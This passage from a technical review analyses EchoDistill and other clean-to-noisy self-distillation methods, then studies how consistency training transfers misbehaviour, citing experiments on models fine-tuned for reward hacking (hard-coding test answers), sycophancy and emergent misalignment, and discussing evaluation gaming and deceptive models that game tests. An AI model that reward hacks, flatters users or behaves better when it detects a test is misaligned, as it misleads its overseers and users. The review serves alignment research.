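Here $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and $b_k$ is the correctness gate, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With task rewards of 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ below 1, the outer limits of −1 and 2 have no effect. GRPO's normalisation turns these rewards into advantages $A_k$, which enter a clipped policy loss,

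$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}=-\frac1K\sum_k\min\big(w_kA_k,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_k,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\big).$$

The weight $w_k$ compares the student with the teacher and replaces the ratio that GRPO normally uses. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\lambda_{\text{policy}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_{\text{distill}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

After training, the developer keeps only the student, so answering a question takes no more compute than before. Luo and colleagues do not report the values they used for $K$, $\beta$, $\epsilon$ or the two $\lambda$ weights, which makes it hard to judge how strongly each part affects training.

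### The correctness gate in three groups

The table shows three groups of four rollouts with invented figures. The task reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta$ is 0.2, and the consistency scores in each group are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Group | Task rewards | Bonuses after the gate | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mixed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.18, 0.10, 0, 0 | +1.07, +0.93, −1.00, −1.00 |
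| All correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.18, 0.10, 0.18, 0.10 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

When every response is wrong, the gate removes all the bonuses and the policy loss has no effect. Without the gate, normalisation would enlarge the small bonuses and reinforce two of the wrong answers. But the gate does not apply to the distillation loss, so the student still learns from the teacher on these questions. This helps if the teacher is right, since GRPO alone learns nothing from them, but if the teacher is wrong, the student moves towards the teacher's mistake.

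In the mixed group, the gate makes little difference, because correct responses score far above wrong ones either way.

When every response is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Two of the four get an advantage of −1, so training makes them less likely even though their answers are correct. Because the advantages are normalised, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.02 changes none of them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) notes the same effect for a bonus that rewards uncommon answers: if the rewards in a group take only two values, the normalised advantages do not depend on the gap between them. Consistency scores as close as 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 would still give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

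One way to avoid this is to add the bonus after normalisation, as in *ExTra* (2026), which rewards correct responses for being unusual. In an all-correct group, each response then gets a small, non-negative advantage whose size the developer controls. Another way is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with a reward that includes a penalty for diverging from the teacher. That penalty has no gate, so when every response fails, the one closest to the teacher still gets the highest advantage.

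An agreement bonus can also have no effect. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a bonus in GRPO training on yes-or-no questions. Within a group, every "yes" earned the same bonus, as did every "no", and the bonus was too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one, so normalisation removed it.

EchoDistill's bonus can rank correct responses only when they are worded differently. The divergence at each token depends on the preceding text, not on the token the student chose there. Four rollouts that all consist of the word "airplane" have identical scores, so their advantages are zero. Scores are more likely to differ when the model answers in full sentences or explains its answer.

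*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) uses a stricter gate for questions about images, giving a bonus only when the responses to two versions of an image are both correct and agree. If each question has one accepted answer in one accepted form, two correct responses always agree, so the agreement check adds nothing. EchoDistill's graded score can still differ between such responses.

### A weight that compares the student with the teacher

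GRPO's usual ratio is an importance-sampling ratio, which corrects for slightly older weights having generated the responses. The ratio compares the old and new weights on the same input, so it is 1 at the first update on a batch.

EchoDistill instead uses

$$w_k(\theta)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x,\tilde a,y_{k,<t})-\operatorname{sg}\left[\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_{k,t}\mid x,a,y_{k,<t})\right]\right).$$

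This weight compares the probability the student assigns to the response, given the noisy recording, with the probability the teacher assigns to it, given the clean one. It is averaged over tokens so that long responses do not get extreme weights merely because of their length. Because the two models receive different recordings, the weight can be far from 1 even before training. Luo and colleagues therefore state that it is not an importance-sampling ratio and that their policy loss is not standard GRPO.

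When clipping does not apply, the update is proportional to $w_kA_k$. The next table shows four invented one-word responses with advantages of +1 or −1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Response | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Weight | Advantage | Effect of the policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, low weight | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.44 | +1 | Makes it more likely, at 0.44 strength |
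| Correct, high weight | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | +1 | None |
| Wrong, low weight | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1 | None |
| Wrong, high weight | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.50 | −1 | Makes it less likely, at 4.5 times strength |

The policy loss stops promoting a correct response once the student's probability is more than 20% above the teacher's, and stops suppressing a wrong response once it is more than 20% below. The strongest updates go to wrong answers that the noise has made much more likely, which are the errors the method is meant to fix. Luo and colleagues present clipping as a limit on extreme differences, but nothing limits the size of the update in the last row.

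The weight is much less effective at raising the probability of correct answers that noise has made less likely. In the first row, the student most needs to learn "airplane", yet the weight reduces the update to less than half its normal size. RLSD, described in *H²SD* (2026), instead strengthens the update to a token in a successful response when the teacher assigns that token a higher probability than the student does. It also clips the weight itself, so the teacher can change the size of an update but not reverse or stop it.

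Averaging mostly hides a single misheard word in a long response. If one token in a 20-token response has a ratio of 4.5 and the others have a ratio of 1, the weight is only 1.08. The distillation loss has to locate the error, as it does in other on-policy methods.

### Results at −10 decibels

Luo and colleagues trained three models on 14,397 pairs of recordings from MMAR, with ten kinds of added noise at seven levels from 30 to −10 decibels. They tested on 3,600 questions from MMAU, another audio benchmark, split evenly among music, everyday sounds and speech. They tested mainly at −10 decibels.

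EchoDistill raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the noisy recordings from 59.33% to 62.94% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 2.44 to 4.81 points). Training corrected 297 of the model's answers but made 167 correct ones wrong. Accuracy on the clean recordings also rose, from 76.56% to 77.56%. Before training, noise lowered the model's accuracy by about 17 points, and EchoDistill recovered roughly a fifth of that loss.

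The other two models gained much less. The table shows accuracy on noisy recordings before and after training, in percent.

| Recordings | Step-Audio-2-mini | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 59.17 → 59.75 | 59.00 → 59.17 | 63.63 → 64.69 |
| Sound | 63.50 → 63.67 | 58.17 → 66.83 | 61.92 → 62.18 |
| Speech | 55.42 → 55.29 | 60.80 → 62.89 | 57.27 → 58.49 |

Averaged over the three kinds of recording, accuracy rose by 0.21 points on Step-Audio-2-mini and 0.85 on MiniCPM-o-2.6. Qwen2.5-Omni's result on everyday sounds accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain across the nine combinations of model and recording type. Agreement between answers to clean and noisy inputs rose on all three models. It rose most on Step-Audio-2-mini, the model whose accuracy improved least, from 72.75% to 80.32%.

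The paper's headline result is that EchoDistill scored 1.63 points higher than the best of four noise-reduction methods, averaged over the nine combinations. Those methods were weak baselines, since even the best averaged 59.81%, slightly below the 59.87% that the untrained models scored with no noise reduction. Two of the others lowered speech accuracy by more than 4 points on at least one model, probably because filtering removed some of the speech along with the noise.

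Fine-tuning on correct answers to noisy recordings is a better comparison. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni trained this way scored 60.31% and 60.00% on the noisy recordings, so training with noise and correct answers accounts for less than a third of EchoDistill's gain. Both versions kept the original model's 76.56% accuracy on clean recordings.

### What the ablation can separate

To find out which parts of the method matter, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni once with each of the following combinations.

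| Training | Accuracy on noisy recordings (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.33 |
| GRPO with the task reward only | 59.94 |
| Distillation only | 61.15 |
| GRPO with a KL term that pulls towards the clean-audio teacher | 61.50 |
| EchoDistill with GRPO's usual ratio | 60.97 |
| EchoDistill without the gate | 61.03 |
| Full EchoDistill | 62.94 |

The teacher contributed more than the task reward did. Distillation alone gained 1.82 points and GRPO alone gained 0.61. A fairly standard combination of the two, GRPO with a KL term, gained 2.17 points, or about 60% of the full method's gain.

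Removing either the gate or the weight lowered the score by about 2 points and left the model slightly worse than distillation alone. If each component were useful by itself, a version with only one of them should have beaten plain distillation. The gate and the weight may work only together, but chance variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. One run per version is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The confidence intervals can't settle it either, because they reflect the choice of test questions and not the randomness of training.

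Luo and colleagues also compared EchoDistill with GRPO plus a KL term on 600 clean recordings, each mixed with two new noise samples. EchoDistill scored 1.17 points higher, but the interval ran from −1.33 to 3.67, so the test does not establish an advantage.

EchoDistill did clearly better than GRPO with a KL term in two other tests. On DREAM-TTS, a benchmark outside the training data, it scored 66.50% at −10 decibels, compared with 60.75%. The second test, on 470 questions, corrupted only the stretch of the recording that mattered most to the model's answer. EchoDistill scored 68.09% and GRPO with a KL term scored 63.83%, but the untrained model scored 68.30%, so EchoDistill led GRPO only because it lost less accuracy. All the trained versions also scored below the untrained model on the clean recordings in this set, including EchoDistill (70.21% against 72.13%), which weakens the case that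 training never reduces clean accuracy.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the balance between the two signals matters a lot. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) mixes the advantages from GRPO and self-distillation with an adjustable weight. The teacher saw extra information about the task rather than a cleaner input. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, a mixture with 0.99 weight on GRPO scored 43.90, compared with 42.91 for GRPO alone. Increasing the weight on GRPO substantially improved on pure self-distillation, whereas distillation was the stronger signal in Luo and colleagues' ablation.

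### Milder noise and other distortions

The benefit fades quickly as the noise weakens. Luo and colleagues measured the change in Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy at five noise levels on a subset of 1,200 questions.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| −10 dB | +6.00 |
| −5 dB | +2.08 |
| 0 dB | +1.17 |
| 5 dB | +0.08 |
| 10 dB | −1.25 |

The gain at −10 decibels is larger on this subset than the 3.61 points on the full set, so the subset favours the method. At every noise level, chance could explain the difference between EchoDistill and GRPO with a KL term.

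The same decline appeared with six kinds of noise absent from training, including rain, keyboard typing and a ticking clock. Accuracy rose by 2.00 points at −10 decibels and 0.78 points at −5, and fell by 0.33 points at 0. Even the gain at −10 decibels is borderline. Its confidence interval, 0.11 to 4.00, excludes zero, but a second statistical test gives a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

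Besides added noise, Luo and colleagues tested recordings with reverberation, clipped peaks, compression, filtering and reduced bandwidth, each at three strengths. EchoDistill had lower accuracy than the untrained model in 10 of these 15 conditions, the same in three and higher in two. The average change was −0.47 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 1.31.

This test left little room for improvement because the distortions lowered the untrained model's score by only about one point, from 76.33% on the clean recordings to an average of 75.36% on the distorted ones. The result shows no transfer to these distortions, but it leaves open whether training would help against reverberation or compression severe enough to lower the score substantially.

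### The same questions with the wrong recording

A model can answer some questions about a recording without using the audio, by picking the most plausible option. To test how much EchoDistill relies on the sound, Luo and colleagues changed the audio but kept the questions the same. "Random" substitutes an unrelated recording, "shuffled" swaps recordings between questions, and "silence" removes the sound. All figures are percentages for the same 1,200 questions.

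| Model | Right recording | Random | Shuffled | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.33 | 52.00 | 54.00 | 55.00 |
| EchoDistill | 63.33 | 56.92 | 60.25 | 59.33 |
| Gain from training | +6.00 | +4.92 | +6.25 | +4.33 |

EchoDistill uses the sound, since it scored 3.08 to 6.42 points higher with the right recording than with the alternatives, and all three intervals exclude zero. In one hand-picked example, the trained model was asked which television show a speaker mentioned. It correctly named *Little Britain* from the noisy recording, named a different show when given an unrelated recording, and asked for more information when given no recording.

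Most of the improvement, however, also appeared without the right recording. Training raised accuracy by 4.33 points when the model was given silence and by 6.25 points when it was given recordings from other questions. It widened the advantage of the right recording over silence by only 1.67 points. Much of the gain therefore probably came from choosing better among the options rather than hearing better through noise. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that greater reliance on the sound does not explain the whole gain, and they point out that a mismatched recording may mislead a model.

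The untrained model's score on silent audio, 55.00%, is also far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Using the noisy recording instead raised the score by only 2.33 points, which is within the margin of error. So these questions are a weak test of hearing at this noise level.

Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing. On 300 of them from another benchmark, an automatic judge rated 38.00% of EchoDistill's answers correct with the right recording, 12.00 points more than with a random recording and 13.67 more than with silence. The untrained model scored 36.00% with the right recording, a 2-point difference that is well within the margin of error.

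### When the clean-audio teacher is wrong

The teacher's mistakes can reach the student in two ways despite the gate. First, the distillation loss pulls the student towards the teacher on every question, even when the teacher is wrong. Second, the student-to-teacher weight can stop the policy loss from correcting the student. If a wrong answer is much more probable under the teacher than under the student, its weight is low and its advantage is negative, so the policy loss doesn't penalise it. If a correct answer is unlikely under the teacher, its weight is high and its advantage is positive, so the policy loss doesn't reinforce it.

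Luo and colleagues divided 3,596 of the test questions by whether the teacher's answer was correct, and split the correct answers by the teacher's confidence. The first three columns show each model's accuracy on the noisy recordings, and the last shows how often the model repeated the teacher's wrong answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Teacher right, more confident | Teacher right, less confident | Teacher wrong | Repeats the teacher's error |
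|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.50 | 67.17 | 39.80 | 33.87 |
| Fine-tuned on noisy recordings | 79.50 | 65.81 | 43.44 | 31.08 |
| GRPO with a KL term | 81.80 | 67.65 | 43.30 | 32.68 |
| EchoDistill with GRPO's usual ratio | 82.46 | 69.01 | 40.43 | 35.06 |
| EchoDistill without the gate | 82.57 | 68.93 | 40.57 | 34.85 |
| EchoDistill | 84.76 | 71.01 | 42.11 | 34.15 |

When the teacher was wrong, EchoDistill gave the correct answer 42.11% of the time, which Luo and colleagues call recovery, and repeated the teacher's error 34.15% of the time. The untrained model already answered 39.80% of these questions correctly, so training added only 2.31 points, less than fine-tuning on correct answers or GRPO with a KL term did. About three-quarters of EchoDistill's overall gain came from questions on which the teacher was right.

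The distillation loss seems more likely than the weight to be the main cause of the weaker results here, because the version with GRPO's usual ratio shares that loss and did even worse. The loss would explain why all three versions of EchoDistill repeated the teacher's errors slightly more often than the untrained model did.

The audit's percentages imply that the teacher was wrong on 1,432 questions, or about 40%. Yet the teacher is the original model given clean recordings, and that model answered 76.56% of the clean questions correctly, which would make it wrong on only about 23%. The discrepancy is unexplained, but the teacher's answers may have been read differently in the audit, so the audit's figures are hard to compare with the main results.

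Luo and colleagues also report that the gate kept 97.79% of the teacher's identifiably wrong answers out of the reward. GRPO with a KL term scores 98.01% on the same measure without a gate, so this figure is not evidence of the gate's effect. In the more informative comparison, between the gated and ungated versions, the gate raised accuracy by 1.54 points on the questions where the teacher was wrong and reduced repeated errors by 0.70 points, again with only one training run for each version.

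## When the clean-input behaviour is itself wrong

Clean-to-noisy training copies whatever the model does on clean inputs, including its misbehaviour. Take any bad behaviour that a developer can detect in responses to both inputs, such as giving dangerous instructions. Let $p_c$ be its rate on clean inputs and $p_n$ its rate on noisy ones. If training closes a share $\lambda$ of the gap, the new noisy rate is

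$$p_n'=p_n+\lambda\,(p_c-p_n).$$

The table applies this to two invented models.

| Clean rate | Noisy rate before training | After closing half the gap | After closing the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Successful training removes nearly all the misbehaviour from the first model's responses to noisy inputs, but triples it in the second model's. In both cases, the misbehaviour rate ends up the same on clean and noisy inputs, so measuring agreement between the two doesn't show whether training made the model better or worse.

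Some additions to a prompt improve a model's behaviour, so its clean-input behaviour can be the worse of the two. Suppose a model writes careless code when a user asks plainly, and better code when the user mentions that a security expert will review it. If a developer treats the mention as irrelevant, self-distillation will teach the model to be careless in both cases. The same applies to evaluation gaming, where a model behaves better when the prompt contains signs of a test. Treating those signs as noise would train the model to behave as badly in tests as it does elsewhere. A developer might welcome this, since the tests would then reveal the model's ordinary behaviour.

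The formula describes average rates on the training prompts, and it applies to other prompts only as far as the training generalises to them. It also assumes a fixed target, which is not the case if the teacher changes during training. Some behaviours also need a careful definition. For example, a model cannot agree with a user who has given no opinion, so to measure sycophancy the developer has to count how often the model chooses the suggested option, as in rate matching.

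### Training models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani tested consistency training on 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. They started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained each to show one of four behaviours:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice.
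- Sycophancy took the form of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic.
- The models with a spurious correlation had learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".

The researchers then applied seven consistency methods and remeasured each behaviour. Across all the methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% and usually rose. The spurious correlation fell in half the runs, as it would if training had no systematic effect.

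Five of the methods have the model answer a set of prompts, then select, filter, revise or score its answers before training on them. They do not pair clean prompts with noisy ones, so only the results for BCT and ACT are directly relevant to clean-to-noisy training. Each method had 20 runs per behaviour, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. The starting rates below are averages across the misaligned models, and the changes are in percentage points.

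| Behaviour | Starting rate (%) | BCT: runs with a fall | BCT: average change | ACT: runs with a fall | ACT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 19 | −48.5 | 20 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | 14 | −13.2 | 6 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 7 | +10.0 | 2 | +18.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, or the rise in sycophancy under ACT. The evidence that BCT increases sycophancy is much weaker, because a method with no effect would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 13 about a quarter of the time.

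Some of the improvement may come from damage to the models. After training, models averaged 25.7% on MMLU with BCT and 28.2% with ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. On GPQA, the BCT models scored 1.5%, far below the guessing rate, which suggests that most of their answers were unusable. A model that can no longer write a working program has little opportunity to cheat on a programming test. For emergent misalignment, the evaluation discarded incoherent answers before calculating the rate, so a damaged model was scored only on its remaining answers. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's MMLU scores by model are inconsistent with its scores by method.

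The experiment also does not show directly whether noisy rates moved towards clean ones, because the researchers did not report how often each model misbehaved on the clean training prompts. They scored emergent misalignment on 56 separate questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Their use of the noisy prompts to induce emergent misalignment does fit the formula. In those prompts, the user says they are willing to take significant risks. If the models gave less reckless advice without that remark, the clean answers were better targets.

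### How much selection matters

Africa and Mani also analyse methods that generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. The score might be the model's own confidence or a rating from another model. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that are misaligned. If $S_{(k)}$ is the highest score among $k$ independent answers, the chance that the selected answer is misaligned is

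$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big].$$

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers tends to give a higher score than taking a single answer. This selection therefore increases misalignment if misalignment becomes more common as scores rise, and reduces it if misalignment becomes less common. In the first case, choosing from more answers can only strengthen the effect.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high, half score low, and 30% of all answers are misaligned.

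| Misaligned among high scorers | Misaligned among low scorers | One answer, no selection | Best of 3 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 20.1% |

Selection cannot push the misalignment rate beyond the rate among the highest-scoring answers, so it has little effect when scores and misalignment are only loosely related. This was usually the case in the experiments, with misalignment rates differing by less than 10 points between the lowest- and highest-scoring answers. In tests on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as training on the best of several.

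For this reason, the researchers attribute most of the effect to training on model-written answers in general. As a control, they trained models on their own most probable answer to each prompt, with no selection. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 16, by 0.8 points. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas four of the five methods that select or process answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Selection and revision may therefore increase sycophancy, although most of the direct comparisons with the control were too small to confirm this.

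These findings apply only partly to clean-to-noisy training. BCT saves one clean answer per prompt, so the result about selection matters only if a developer chooses among several clean answers. In that case, using a separate model to choose doesn't guarantee that sycophancy won't increase. When the researchers used a separate reward model, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average.

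Self-training also cannot explain most of BCT's effect. In matched runs, BCT reduced reward hacking by 34.4 points more than the control. The difference could come from pairing clean answers with noisy prompts or from damage to the model. Africa and Mani describe the general cause as a shift between the training answers and the model's own answers, measured by KL divergence. In BCT, that shift is the gap between clean and noisy answers that the method is meant to close. The size of this gap indicates how much behaviour could change, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the quality of the clean answers.

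The researchers attribute the contrast between behaviours to reward hacking being brittle and sycophancy being stable. As evidence, they compared the answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts, and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This comparison did not test whether a behaviour survives when the cue is removed, which is the kind of stability relevant to clean-to-noisy training. The pattern also may not hold for larger models. At 70 billion parameters, the five methods without paired prompts increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. The researchers did not test BCT or ACT at that size.

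### Why other studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma models using BCT and ACT. The two experiments differed in almost every relevant way.

| | Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary models that usually answer well | Models trained to confirm users' answers, some without prior instruction tuning |
| Clean prompt | A multiple-choice question | A request to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers |
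| Noisy prompt | The same question with a user's wrong suggestion | The user's own wrong calculation, followed by "Is this right?" |
| Test | Avoiding a wrong suggestion on MMLU | Correcting a wrong calculation, as judged by GPT-4o |

Africa and Mani emphasise the starting models, which in their view were already so sycophantic that their clean answers often contained the bad behaviour. One of their comparisons supports the broader claim that the starting model matters. The five methods without paired prompts raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points on the version already trained with instruction tuning and human feedback.

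However, their explanation does not fit their example training pair. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without including an answer from the user, so the model has no suggestion to agree with. A competent reply gives 7. In the noisy prompt, the user suggests 14, and training on the clean reply would teach the model to correct the mistake.

The rise would make sense if some clean prompts contained a correct answer from the user. The saved reply would then confirm that answer, and BCT would train the model to give the same confirmation to a user who was wrong. The paper describes sycophancy data in which users give correct answers and the model confirms them, but it does not say whether any of these examples were used as clean prompts.

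The paper may also have used a different version of BCT. The main text describes fine-tuning on a saved answer, as in earlier work, but the appendix gives a loss that compares token probabilities over the ending shared by the clean and noisy sequences. If those sequences contain only the prompts, the example pair shares little beyond the markers that close a user's turn, and the loss would not cover the answer.

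Chance could explain BCT's rise in sycophancy, so there is little conflict to resolve for that method. ACT's rise is real for these misaligned models, but the starting model, the prompt pairs and the loss of general ability are all possible causes. A study could separate these causes by training an ordinary model and a misaligned one on the same pairs, giving both the same test, and reporting how each answered the clean prompts before training.

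### Keeping bad answers out of the targets

The most direct remedy is to discard bad clean answers, as Irpan and colleagues did when they kept harmful requests only if the model had refused them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clean answers are bad. A check that catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones leaves 30 bad and 665 good, so the share of bad answers falls from 30% to 4.3%.

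Such a check applies to individual answers, which is enough for BCT because the saved answer is the target. Methods that use the teacher's token probabilities need the model to behave well on the prompt in general. If the model misbehaves on a prompt 30% of the time, a single sampled answer will pass even a perfect check 70% of the time. Requiring all of eight sampled answers to pass reduces this to about 6%, while a prompt on which the model misbehaves 2% of the time still passes 85% of the time.

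Filtering out bad answers leaves the model untrained on the prompts it handles worst, so its behaviour on those prompts depends on how training on the others generalises. Filtering also requires someone to recognise a bad answer, which is easy for a refusal and much harder for a plausible argument for a wrong conclusion.

Checking answers against a key works where a key exists, but a wrong answer is not always a bad target. If the model makes the same mistake whether or not the user suggests an answer, training on that mistake still teaches it to ignore the suggestion. Irpan and colleagues note that their approach, unlike an earlier sycophancy dataset, also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. To keep out the teacher's errors, the check against the key also has to apply to every part of the loss. EchoDistill's correctness gate applies only to the reward, and Luo and colleagues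 found that the trained model still repeated about a third of its teacher's errors.

Replacing the model's answers with those of a stronger model is a less certain solution. Africa and Mani mixed answers from other models into the training data for reward hacking. Replacing half the answers with those of a 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the benefit of training, while using answers from an 8-billion-parameter model roughly doubled the benefit. The paper describes the smaller model inconsistently, and some reported reductions are larger than the stated starting rate, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the exact figures.

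Imran and colleagues note that rate matching can instead use the lowest rate among several versions of a prompt as its target. If the clean rate is 30% and the noisy rate is 10%, both would then move towards 10%. This is useful only for behaviours that a developer always wants less of, and no experiment has tested it. Their optional anchor reward would not help, because it would preserve a bad clean rate.

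### Weighting by agreement

Where nobody can check the answers, a developer might give more weight to targets that stay the same when the teacher's context changes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSD*, tested such a scheme in on-policy self-distillation. Their teacher sees the question with a correct answer and an explanation, and the student sees only the question, so the two do not form a clean and noisy pair. Three further copies of the teacher each see a different solved example and score the student's response. Tokens on which these scores vary receive the weight

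$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+\gamma\,\hat\delta_t},$$

where $\hat\delta_t$ is the rescaled variance of the scores, capped at 10, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The researchers replaced the correct answer in the teacher's context with a wrong one in 5% to 20% of training examples, using 2,000 questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark. With uncorrupted data, accuracy was 82.4% for agreement weighting alone and 82.7% for the full method. Corruption changed these figures by at most 0.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.2 points, but the corruption there was much more direct because the wrong answers were the training targets.

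The result is weak evidence for agreement weighting. The untrained model already scored 81.5% and training had added only about a point, so there was little improvement for bad supervision to undo. The published setting for the full method is $\gamma=0.001$, which keeps every token's weight at or above 0.99, too close to 1 to give the student much protection from a misled teacher. The stability more likely comes from the fact that the teacher only scores text the student wrote, so the student never has to copy the wrong answer.

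Jin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement identifies errors. They sampled 2,000 responses from the untrained model, of which 417 were wrong. The error rate was 36.5% in the tenth of responses with the most disagreement and 16.2% in the half with the least. Disagreement therefore helps somewhat to identify errors, but the half with the least disagreement still contained about 39% of them. When one wrong and one right response were picked at random, the wrong one had more disagreement only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

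Wrong answers planted in a minority of examples are also an easier problem than a general fault such as sycophancy or carelessness. Every copy of the teacher is likely to share a general fault, so agreement between the copies will be high. One method tested by Africa and Mani keeps only the answers that a model repeats in another format. It raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average, and in matched runs it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than training on unselected answers did.

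### Measuring both rates

A developer can detect the basic problem before training by sampling responses to clean and noisy prompts and comparing how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. If a misbehaviour is more common on the clean prompts, training is likely to make the noisy responses worse. Africa and Mani recommend using supervised training or human feedback to correct stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, then testing the model for misbehaviour again afterwards.

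The second test must also cover behaviour that the training did not target. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests on which lower scores are safer, the average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. BCT models averaged only 0.015, but they also scored near chance on general tests, so it is hard to attribute their low average to better judgement.

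Detecting rare misbehaviour takes large samples. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 clean responses on average, a test of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding nothing. Deception is even harder to detect, because a deceptive model may also game the evaluation. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent behaviour, and consistency training tended to strengthen coherent behaviours in their experiments.

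## When noise hides what the answer depends on

The teacher's answer on the clean input, even when correct, is a poor target if noise has removed the information that the answer depends on. Suppose customers phone in orders for either fifteen or fifty boxes, and noise covers the end of the number so that the two words sound the same. The teacher receives the clean recording and gives the right number a probability of 0.99. The student receives only the noisy recording, which isn't enough to determine the number. The customer said "fifteen" in 70% of the training calls that sound like this.

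### The best a student can do

The student has to use one distribution $p$ for all of these calls, while the teacher's distribution $q_c$ changes with the clean call $c$. Training minimises the average divergence between them. With forward KL, this average splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_c\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_c\,\|\,\bar q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p),$$

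where $\bar q$ is the average of the teacher's distributions. Only the second part depends on the student, and it is zero when $p=\bar q$. The best student therefore gives "fifteen" a probability of $0.7\times 0.99+0.3\times 0.01=0.696$, or about 0.70. The first part, 0.56 nats here, remains however long training continues. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result for teachers that have seen a worked solution, and add that the best student is at least as uncertain as its teachers are on average.

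The averaging result holds only for forward KL, as *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out. With reverse KL,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_c)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,g/Z\big)-\ln Z,\qquad g(a)=e^{\mathbb{E}_c\ln q_c(a)},\quad Z=\sum_a g(a).$$

The best student is now $g/Z$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For "fifteen", $g$ is $0.99^{0.7}\times 0.01^{0.3}=0.249$, and for "fifty" it is 0.040, so the student gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.86.

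The gap between the two answers grows as the teacher becomes surer, even though the noise hides exactly as much as before.

| Teacher's probability for the right number | Student's probability for "fifteen", forward KL | Student's probability for "fifteen", reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The choice of divergence matters when missing information prevents the student from matching the teacher, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) also argues. NOPD scores better with reverse KL, but this does not settle which divergence to use, since the test images were undistorted. *DemoPSD* (2026) uses a geometric mixture of teacher and student because it is sharper than an ordinary average. In the phone example, that sharpness is a fault because the student assigns 86% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

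If both students always output their most probable answer, both output "fifteen" and are right 70% of the time. The difference matters to a program that uses the probabilities. A phone system that asks the customer to repeat any number with a probability below 0.8 would do so for the forward-KL student's guess but accept the reverse-KL student's.

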